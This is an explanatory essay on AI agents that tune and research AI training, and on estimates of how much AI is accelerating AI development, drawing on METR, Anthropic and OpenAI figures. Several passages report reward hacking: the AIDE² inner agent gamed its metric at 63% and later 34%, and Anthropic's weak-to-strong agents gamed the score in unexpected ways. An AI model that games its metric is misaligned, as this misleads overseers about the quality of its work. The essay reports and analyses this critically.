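In the largest of these 2026 tests, Zhou and colleagues compared µP with their fitted law by using each to choose learning rates for models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted law did better at both sizes. After a final phase with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% with the fitted law and 42.2% with µP on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On a Chinese equivalent, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%. These are small differences between single models, but the fitted law was also ahead for most of training.

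Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from separate learning rates for different parts of the model, which seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli. Zhou and colleagues attribute their result to newer models normalising the vectors used in attention, which prevents the instability that µP was designed to avoid. Their single learning rate also falls more slowly with model size than the one in Kalra and Barkeshli's standard model, so the embedding probably still learned fast enough.

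Transfer becomes less reliable when more than the width changes. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a learning rate on CIFAR, a set of small photographs, and used µP to transfer it to larger networks trained on ImageNet, which has far more and larger images. The µP model had lower training accuracy than one with standard scaling, and its test accuracy stalled halfway through training, which suggests the steps were too large for part of the network. Transfer worked better in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026). Settings from a model with 38 million active parameters, trained on a billion tokens, also worked in larger models and longer runs, with losses close to those of well-tuned standard models.

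Tuning the learning rate on a small proxy model is useful only if the best learning rate settles faster than performance does as models grow, according to *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026). Otherwise, a proxy large enough to reveal the right value is nearly as good as the target model and may take nearly as much compute to train. Kalra and Barkeshli add that the loss should become less sensitive to the learning rate as models grow, so that small errors in the predicted rate matter less.

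### Which gains from five-minute runs should carry over

Some changes only give the model a head start. Suppose a shorter warmup lets it reach any given score 200 steps sooner. That saves 20% of a 1,000-step run but only 0.2% of a 100,000-step run, which is too little to notice. Other changes speed up early progress but worsen the final result, so a gain in a short run can become a loss in a longer one. A smaller batch can help in a five-minute run, but according to Step Law, a run on 1,000 times as much data needs a batch about 50 times larger. The shallow models that win short contests stop improving sooner than deeper ones.

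| Change found in five-minute runs | What to expect in a long run |
|---|---|
| Correction of a coding error | Should carry over |
| Faster code with the same output | Should carry over if the large run has the same bottleneck |
| New architecture that wins at several sizes and lengths | Probably carries over |
| Learning rate or batch size | Needs conversion with µP or a fitted law |
| Weight decay or dropout | Needs new tuning |
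| Shorter warmup | Gain probably fades |
| Smaller batch or shallower model | May reverse |

The changes that Karpathy's agent found on 12 layers carried over to 24, which is encouraging but covers only one doubling of depth. Before a much larger step, it is worth checking whether the gain shrinks with longer training. An engineer can train the old and new versions for 5, 20 and 80 minutes with three seeds each, which takes about ten and a half hours on one GPU. If the new version leads by 0.010 bits per byte after 5 minutes and by 0.004 after 20, but trails by 0.002 after 80, it should not go into the large run. If the lead holds steady at all three lengths, the next test is a wider model, with the learning rate adjusted for the new width in both versions.

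## Extending the loop from tuning to research

Before a tuner runs its first trial, people have already chosen the problem, the score and often the list of settings to tune. Making those choices is part of research, so an AI system that takes over more of them comes closer to doing research. It therefore helps to sort the evidence by what the system has to decide.

| What the AI system decides | What people have already decided | Example |
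|---|---|---|
| Values of settings | The settings to vary, the code and the score | Pick a learning rate |
| Code | The score and the rules for a valid result | Make a training script faster |
| Training algorithm | The starting model and the final test | Replace the loss function |
| The question | A broad aim at most | Decide which problem deserves the next six months |

Mistakes also take longer to discover further down the table. A team can spot a bad learning rate within minutes but may work for months on a badly chosen research question before anyone notices.

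### Code under a fixed score

Anthropic runs the same optimisation test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites, runs and times the code, then tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

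Speed-ups multiply, so a factor of 52 is equivalent to almost three successive fourfold improvements. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers shouldn't take it as a speed-up of real training. It considers the comparisons between models and with a person more informative. However, the human figure covers at most one working day, so it doesn't show how far a person would get in a week.

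Code that experts have already optimised has much less room for improvement. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models rewrite programs and automatic tests select the best versions. AlphaEvolve made one of the central calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, but this shortened the training as a whole by only 1%, probably because the calculation had taken up only about 5% of the time. Saving 1% of a very large training run is still worth a lot of money.

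METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested people working with AI on a similar task. The pilot in its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because both groups had an AI model, this figure measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the advantage of using AI over working without it.

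*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's wider evaluations that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

A task can be easy to score but hard to do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 about its own agents. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Engineers can usually measure whether inference code works and how fast it is, so the lack of a clear score probably doesn't explain the failures.

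### When the code belongs to a research agent

An AI system can also improve the code of a research agent. Weco AI's AIDE is an agent for machine-learning engineering that searches a tree of candidate programs, running them and refining the promising ones. In July 2026 Weco announced AIDE², which Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* describes as an outer loop that rewrites the inner research agent and selects the improvements. The outer loop edits the harness, the code around a language model that determines what the model reads, which tools it has and how its experiments follow one another.

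Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that after eight days without human help, the system had a better harness than the one experts had tuned by hand for two years. Two years is about 90 times as long as eight days in calendar time, but a fair comparison would count the hours the experts spent on the harness and the compute both sides used.

According to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), the rate at which the inner agent gamed its metric fell from 63% to 34% over seven versions because the outer loop judged each version on a hidden metric. Even at the lower rate, users have to check the agent's results carefully.

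AIDE² is better evidence of a gain in the ability to make improvements than a tuned model would be, because it produces a system for making improvements. But a single, unchanged outer loop could have produced all seven versions. Evidence of recursive self-improvement would require the rewritten agent to run the outer loop and outperform the original agent in that role in repeated swap tests.

### Changing the training algorithm

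*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates tuning from algorithm design by what a change affects. Tuning changes numbers that the training algorithm takes as given, while algorithm design changes the algorithm itself, for example the loss that the model minimises or the rule that updates its weights. The length of the edit doesn't matter, since a single new line can replace the update rule. Chi and colleagues expect most of any compounding gains to come from better algorithms, because every later training run can use them.

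Other benchmarks test algorithm design only indirectly. In PostTrainBench, an agent trains a base model to follow instructions and tries to beat the version the model's developer released. Chi and colleagues point out that the agent gains most by assembling good data and choosing a good starting model. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of skill with data than of skill at designing algorithms.

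AI4AI-Bench, released in August 2026, uses ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one GPU to read the code, change it and test ideas on a quick substitute for the final test. It submits only the code. The organisers then run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator that the agent could not access. They run the original code on the same hardware, with the same time limit and evaluator.

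A score of 0.1 means that the new code does as well as the original, and 1 means a perfect result. Above 0.1, the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 · (result − original) / (perfect − original)

In one task, the original code produces a model that follows 42.4% of a set of instructions. Claude Opus 5's version of the code raised this to 62.2%, which is 34% of the way from 42.4% to 100%, so it scored 0.41.

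Chi and colleagues tested six systems at various levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations. The average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250, and the weakest system, GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 0.117. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent's code did worse than the original or produced no usable model. When the task was to fine-tune a model to write code, only one of the 29 configurations clearly beat the original, raising accuracy from 12.7% to 13.8%.

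The scale makes the agents look worse than they are, because no algorithm could reach some of the perfect scores. One task's perfect score is a perplexity of 1, which would require a language model to predict every word of a text with certainty. The benchmark also has no human participants, so it is unclear how well a good researcher would do in four hours. The share of attempts that did worse than the original is easier to interpret, but each configuration attempted each task only once, so some small losses may be noise.

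The agents' changes are at least as informative as their scores. Chi and colleagues had a language model classify 263 sets of changes. In 141 of them (54%), the agent changed only settings for the run, such as its length, learning rate or which checkpoint to keep. The other 122 also changed how the model learned, through the loss, the update rule, the data or an additional training signal. Those 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the other 141.

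Attempting an algorithmic change wouldn't necessarily raise an agent's score by 0.1, because the stronger systems attempted such changes more often and might have scored higher anyway. Much of the gap also comes from one task, in which a model learns to solve board puzzles. Without that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

The board puzzles also show how loosely the term "algorithm design" can apply. The original code trains the model by reinforcement learning, and the trained model solves 17% of unseen puzzles. Six of the 29 configurations solved all or nearly all of them. The submissions with perfect scores generated many boards, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This is a clever solution, but it doesn't improve reinforcement learning, and it works only where a program can calculate the best move. Excluding this task lowers Opus 5's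 average from 0.250 to about 0.205.

Two other cases look more like ordinary good research. One task was to remove weights from a language model in a single pass while damaging it as little as possible. An agent added two rounds of retraining in which the reduced model learned from the original, and perplexity fell from 53.4 to about 13. An early attempt had given a perplexity of 572, which the agent traced to a bug that overwrote the first layer's input. The other task was to combine 72 image-recognition models by averaging their weights. An agent first built a test rig that evaluated a combination in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then used it to compare five methods. Both agents relied on known techniques, but each worked out what was limiting it before changing the algorithm, a step that Chi and colleagues found to be rare.

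As reasoning effort increased from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of agents that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of the increase in score reflects fewer failed submissions, because 12 of the 19 attempts that produced no usable model came from the two lowest settings.

### A whole project with a fixed goal

In April 2026 Anthropic reported on agents that had carried out a research project from the first hypotheses to the final result. The question was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Anthropic used Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak teacher and Qwen 3-4B-Base as the strong student, and measured success as

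performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that scores 79.4% has recovered 97%.

Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23%. The agents then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. According to The Decoder, the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction. They shared a forum and could submit their methods to an evaluation server for scoring.

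The difference is large, but the agents had more time and more freedom. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, roughly a seventh of the agents' total. The people also worked from existing methods, while the agents could try anything that raised the score. Anthropic reports in its technical account that some agents gamed the metric in ways its researchers hadn't expected.

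Anthropic also writes that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", while The Decoder reported in its headline that the results vanished in production. The agents had developed their methods by testing them repeatedly on small models, so some of their findings may have suited only those models.

A follow-up in August 2026 did better in this respect. Anthropic had Claude agents train models to improve their scores on public benchmarks for common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For deception, the agents' best method closed more of the gap to a perfect safety score than experienced researchers' ideas did. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and held up in a separate audit that used multi-turn conversations. These two results are much stronger evidence than a high score on the benchmark the agents were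 trying to improve, though the step up to a production model may be much larger.

In both projects, people chose the problem and decided how to score it. Anthropic's researchers concluded from the first project that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, because agents can work on almost any problem that can be scored reliably. If they are right, writing good evaluations becomes some of the most valuable work a researcher can do. AI systems have so far been poor at it.

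### Deciding what to do next

METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings about evaluation design can hold if a design can be competent but not worth running.

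METR's staff design evaluations, so they may also judge proposals strictly. Most research ideas fail, including those of human researchers, so it would help to know how many human proposals the staff would have found useful. The improvement within a year suggests that the number of useful AI proposals may not stay at zero for long.

Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

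The selection favoured the models, since Anthropic had picked moments at which the person's choice could have been better. It also ran the test on 127 moments at which the person had made a strong move, and there the models won only about 20%. If both rates held for research in general, Mythos Preview would be better than the researcher overall only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours:

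0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%

Researchers of that quality would not keep their jobs at Anthropic for long, so the models' judgement was probably still clearly worse than theirs. The comparison also relies on the judge's guesses about where the models' suggestions would have led, because nobody carried them out. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is likely to be real, but its size is uncertain. A model that does well where people go wrong could still be useful as a second opinion, if the researcher can tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

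OpenAI draws a similar boundary when describing its own progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system can write code and run experiments but doesn't have to choose the research question. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

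The intern also needs a good deal of supervision. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By November, according to Udinmwen, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share, although output of every type had grown since January. This is weak evidence about what agents can do, because OpenAI counted tokens, and a decision to drop a project takes only a sentence while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. OpenAI says more directly that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

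In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) addresses this broader question using InnovationEval, a new test from the research group Epoch AI. He concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

### Is choosing problems the scarce part?

Anthropic argues that AI could automate most research even if it never learned to choose problems well. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at parts of this work. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to a debugging option. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. If people can hand over such work, each person can direct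 many more projects.

Anthropic itself raises the objection that the remaining human work matters most. An agent that runs experiments quickly is of limited use if they are the wrong experiments. Anthropic's experience lends this some support. Its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so they have to choose more often than before.

Both sides may be right about different kinds of research, because good judgement matters more when each trial takes more time or computing power. Suppose one idea in 20 works. An agent that picks ideas at random can try 60 in five hours if each takes five minutes, and it has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If each trial instead takes a large training run and the laboratory can run only five, the agent's chance falls to 23%, while a researcher whose ideas work one time in four has a 76% chance.

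Small-scale trials can therefore replace judgement, but only if their results hold at full scale. That is fairly likely for a bug fix or faster code. In the weak-to-strong project, however, a near-perfect result on small models did not carry over cleanly to production. When the benefit of an idea shows only in a large model, someone has to decide which ideas to test at that scale, and this decision is no easier when each idea is a small step.

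Choosing a score is a separate problem, because more trials don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. An agent that runs a thousand experiments against a flawed evaluation is more likely to exploit the flaw than one that runs ten. METR's result on evaluation design therefore matters more for the dispute than the models' success at optimisation. But it is only indirect evidence of whether a model can pick important problems, because designing an evaluation is still a well-defined assignment. Testing that directly would mean following the model's choices for months or years.

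Anthropic suggests that research taste may be just another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% on next steps and METR's higher ratings for newer models fit that view. The main reason to expect slower progress is that research taste is harder to train. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to a choice of research direction, which may take a long time to prove right or wrong. Records of past research could supply some of the missing feedback, but even a large laboratory has far fewer finished projects than there are mathematics problems with known answers.

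## Estimating how much these loops speed up AI development

Karpathy's agent cut the time needed to train nanochat's model by 11%. One way to value such a saving is to ask how long the field would normally take to achieve the same. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes algorithms roughly three times as efficient each year. Training in 1.80 hours instead of 2.02 is an efficiency gain of 1.12, so the saving is worth

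ln(1.12) / ln(3) ≈ 0.10 years

or a little over five weeks of progress, once. If algorithms now improve tenfold each year, the same saving is worth less than three weeks.

Even that is probably too high. Two of the agent's larger changes corrected oversights in Karpathy's code, and a leading laboratory that never made those mistakes would gain nothing from the corrections. A laboratory would need about ten compounding savings of this size to match one normal year of progress, and savings that its engineers would soon have found anyway barely speed up development.

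### Speeding up part of the work

Tuning is only one part of developing a model. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for parallel computers, gives the overall effect of speeding up one part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, one of which is spent on tuning. If tuning took no time, the project would take nine weeks and be 1.11 times as fast.

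| Share of the work | Speed-up of that share | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | free | 1.11 |
| 60% | 10 times | 2.2 |
| 60% | free | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 |

If 60% of the work becomes ten times faster, the untouched 40% takes up 87% of the new total time. Making the automated part a hundred times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.2 times to 2.5 times. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve's faster calculation shortened Gemini's training by just 1%, and a 52-fold speed-up on a coding test doesn't make research 52 times as fast.

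The law needs care when applied to research because it assumes that steps follow one another and that the amount of work is fixed. A search that runs overnight may delay nobody, so automating it saves less time than its share of GPU hours suggests. A team with automated tuning might also tune every new design properly instead of rejecting some after testing them only at the old learning rate, which would improve its results without shortening the project.

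### What would make the gains compound

A one-time saving moves progress forward by a few weeks, and a lasting 2.2-fold speed-up raises its pace to a new constant level. The pace keeps rising only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A training method that needs less compute can do this by freeing chips for more experiments, and a more capable model can do it by proposing better ones.

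Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this feedback into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop accelerates by itself only if the three links together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Economists describe the last link with a number, r: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the amount of AI labour the chips can supply. Ignoring any limit from experiments, the time between doublings changes by a constant factor:

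time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes four months, the next three take about 3.2, 2.5 and 2.0 months. If r is 0.7, they take about 5.4, 7.2 and 9.8 months. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes four months. With r at 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, so it has to break down at some point, but AI could improve a great deal before then.

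Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for rapid acceleration in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered an AI system that could do all of the research that people at AI companies do, and judged from past progress that r was probably above 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. If they are right, software could improve faster and faster without additional chips. But laboratories added compute as well as researchers over the same period, so some of the progress that seems to come from research labour may have come from larger experiments. In that case, r for labour alone is lower.

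The argument also applies only once AI does nearly all of the work. If people still choose the problems and design the evaluations, their pace limits how much an automated tuner can speed up development, as in Amdahl's law. But in an earlier version of the same post, Davidson expected fully automated AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if the gains didn't compound.

### Can labour replace compute?

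An AI system that thinks of a hundred experiments still needs chips to run them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. With research labour L and experiment compute K, both set to 1 at the start and weighted equally, a standard formula for research effort is

effort = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1, where the formula can't be used directly, effort is √(L · K). The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute doesn't.

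| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | no limit |

The row for 0.5 gives the same results as Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up. When the elasticity is below 1, the speedup has a limit, however many AI researchers are added. Above 1, labour can replace compute indefinitely, though each addition helps less than the one before.

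Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, σ was about 2.6. In a second model, which accounted for how the growing size of frontier models increases the compute needed for each realistic experiment, σ was about zero. Four companies over a decade provide little data, and the two estimates are on opposite sides of 1, so the study leaves the dispute open. It does show that much of the dispute depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

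Small experiments are often enough for tuning, but other ideas may show their benefit only in large models. Davidson calls these scale-dependent algorithms and thinks progress could slow considerably if they matter and the largest training runs stop growing. A laboratory could then automate all of its small-scale tuning and still have to wait for more chips to test these ideas.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

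Models of feedback need data on how fast progress is. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, who spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

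The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Including unreleased models changes this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models make that reading hard to defend. With the newest ones included, the estimate rose to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

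The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. When METR varied its choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, a year of acceleration would be worth about five extra weeks, as much as the single saving in nanochat. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Models also already score near the top of the benchmarks, which consist of well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up on such tasks were 1.3 or 3.

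How much of the acceleration comes from AI is a separate estimate. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and describes this as substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

so AI would by itself have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the 1.4 from all developers is closer to the truth for Anthropic, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

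Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that it had seen such evidence and to describe it in general terms. Because METR saw the evidence, the conclusion is more credible than a company's own claim, but the public still has to trust METR's judgment.

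METR's arrangement with Anthropic also warrants scrutiny. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR as closely tied to the industry and the report as commissioned by Anthropic. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. None of this suggests that METR inflated the figure. Anthropic could even have preferred a lower one before going public, given its chief executive's calls for a slowdown.

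METR's assessment gives no separate figures for hyperparameter tuning, training-prompt generation or any other stage of model training, so the 1.7x speed-up covers everything from debugging to data preparation. If, hypothetically, tuning and prompt generation made up a tenth of AI's contribution, they would account for a speed-up of about 7%. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers told METR they saw early signs that this could change soon.

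### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, it must have sped up the researchers by more, because they are only one input. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out a simple version of the calculation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. About two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, and research on algorithms needs both labour and experiment compute:

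pace of progress = ⅔ · L^0.55 · K^0.45 + ⅓

L is how many times as fast the staff work in everything they do, including meetings and thinking, and K is experiment compute relative to its usual trend. With K at 1, staff who work 4 times as fast raise the pace to about 1.75 times its usual level. To double the pace, they would have to work 5.3 times as fast.

Under the formula, a pace of 1.7 corresponds to staff who work about 3.7 times as fast. This estimate is sensitive to the weight given to labour relative to compute. Greenblatt considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the estimate is about 11 times at 0.3 and 2.8 times at 0.7.

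Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a higher figure. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that for overall progress to double, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months at the higher pace, the labour required may grow to about 10 times. She stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

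Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks such figures are implausible and tests them with a trade-off. If AI made everyone 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its frontier models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was that a team would give up 30% of its compute to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. In the formula above, labour has to be about 1.3 times as fast to make up for that loss, since

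0.7^(−0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.3

This survey is a useful check because respondents say what they would sacrifice rather than guess a multiple. However, it compares frontier models with GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers, so the speed-up over working without AI must be larger than 1.3. The survey doesn't show how much larger.

Tadepalli's other objection is harder to answer. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If experiment compute is at twice its trend, the formula gives a pace of 1.24 without any help from AI. Staff would then have to work 2.7 times as fast to explain the full 1.9, compared with 4.7 times if compute had stayed on trend. A figure for Anthropic's experiment compute would narrow the estimate considerably.

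The compute question also affects what the acceleration implies about feedback. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts AI labour caused the acceleration should conclude that research effort yields more than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up. He first wrote that the result ruled out strong bottleneck views, in which extra labour barely helps while compute grows at its usual rate. Six days later he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme of these views. The weaker claim seems right, because a bottleneck that caps progress at several times the present pace would fit the data just as well. Anthropic would not have reached that cap yet.

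### Code counts and staff surveys

According to Salvaggio, Anthropic announced in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. The share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up development. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time, and AI does 80% of that work without taking any of the researcher's time. By Amdahl's law, the researcher becomes 1.3 times as fast, not five times. Greenblatt argues more generally that AI doing 90% of the work can be worth much less than people working ten times as fast.

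The amount of code is somewhat more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate how much more productive this would make researchers. If coding and all other work matter equally and only coding has sped up, output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so researchers would be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. All the models Kwa tried gave a figure above 2, but he notes that others at METR disagree.

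The calculation assumes that each line is as useful as before. AI often writes longer code for the same job, and because writing code now takes less effort, people build things they would not have bothered with before. If code is now 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is barely useful, the real increase is 2.7 times, and the productivity gain falls to about 1.6 times. Kwa acknowledges both problems. A team inside Anthropic could measure the extra length fairly easily by shortening samples of old and new code as far as possible without changing what they do.

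Some of the highest estimates come from staff surveys. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites two at Anthropic. In September 2025, 30 heavy users of Claude's coding tool reported a median speed-up of 1.25x. By April 2026, with Mythos Preview, the average was 4x. The two surveys used different kinds of average, so the rise is less certain than it looks. By October, the figure in informal emoji polls on the company's internal chat had reached 12x.

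People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In an early METR experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A later experiment measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) concluded that the cited results provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

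The meaning of "4 times as productive" is also unclear. It could mean that last week's tasks would have taken 4 times as long without AI, but some of those tasks were done only because AI made them quick. An engineer who asks Claude for twenty charts may report a large speed-up, even if they would have drawn at most two by hand. Greenblatt guessed that, with Mythos Preview, AI was as useful as having all staff work about 1.55 times as fast. In the formula, that raises the pace of progress by only about 18%. His guess predates METR's assessment, and he had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

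Of these measures, only the benchmark index tracks model capabilities directly. The code figures and surveys measure activity or opinion, and estimating the pace of AI development from them requires a model of how research works. They are most useful for checking whether METR's figure is possible, but they don't rule out much because estimates of staff speed-up range from 1.3 to 12.

### Forecasts

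*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Futures Project's new forecasts, published five days after METR's assessment. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

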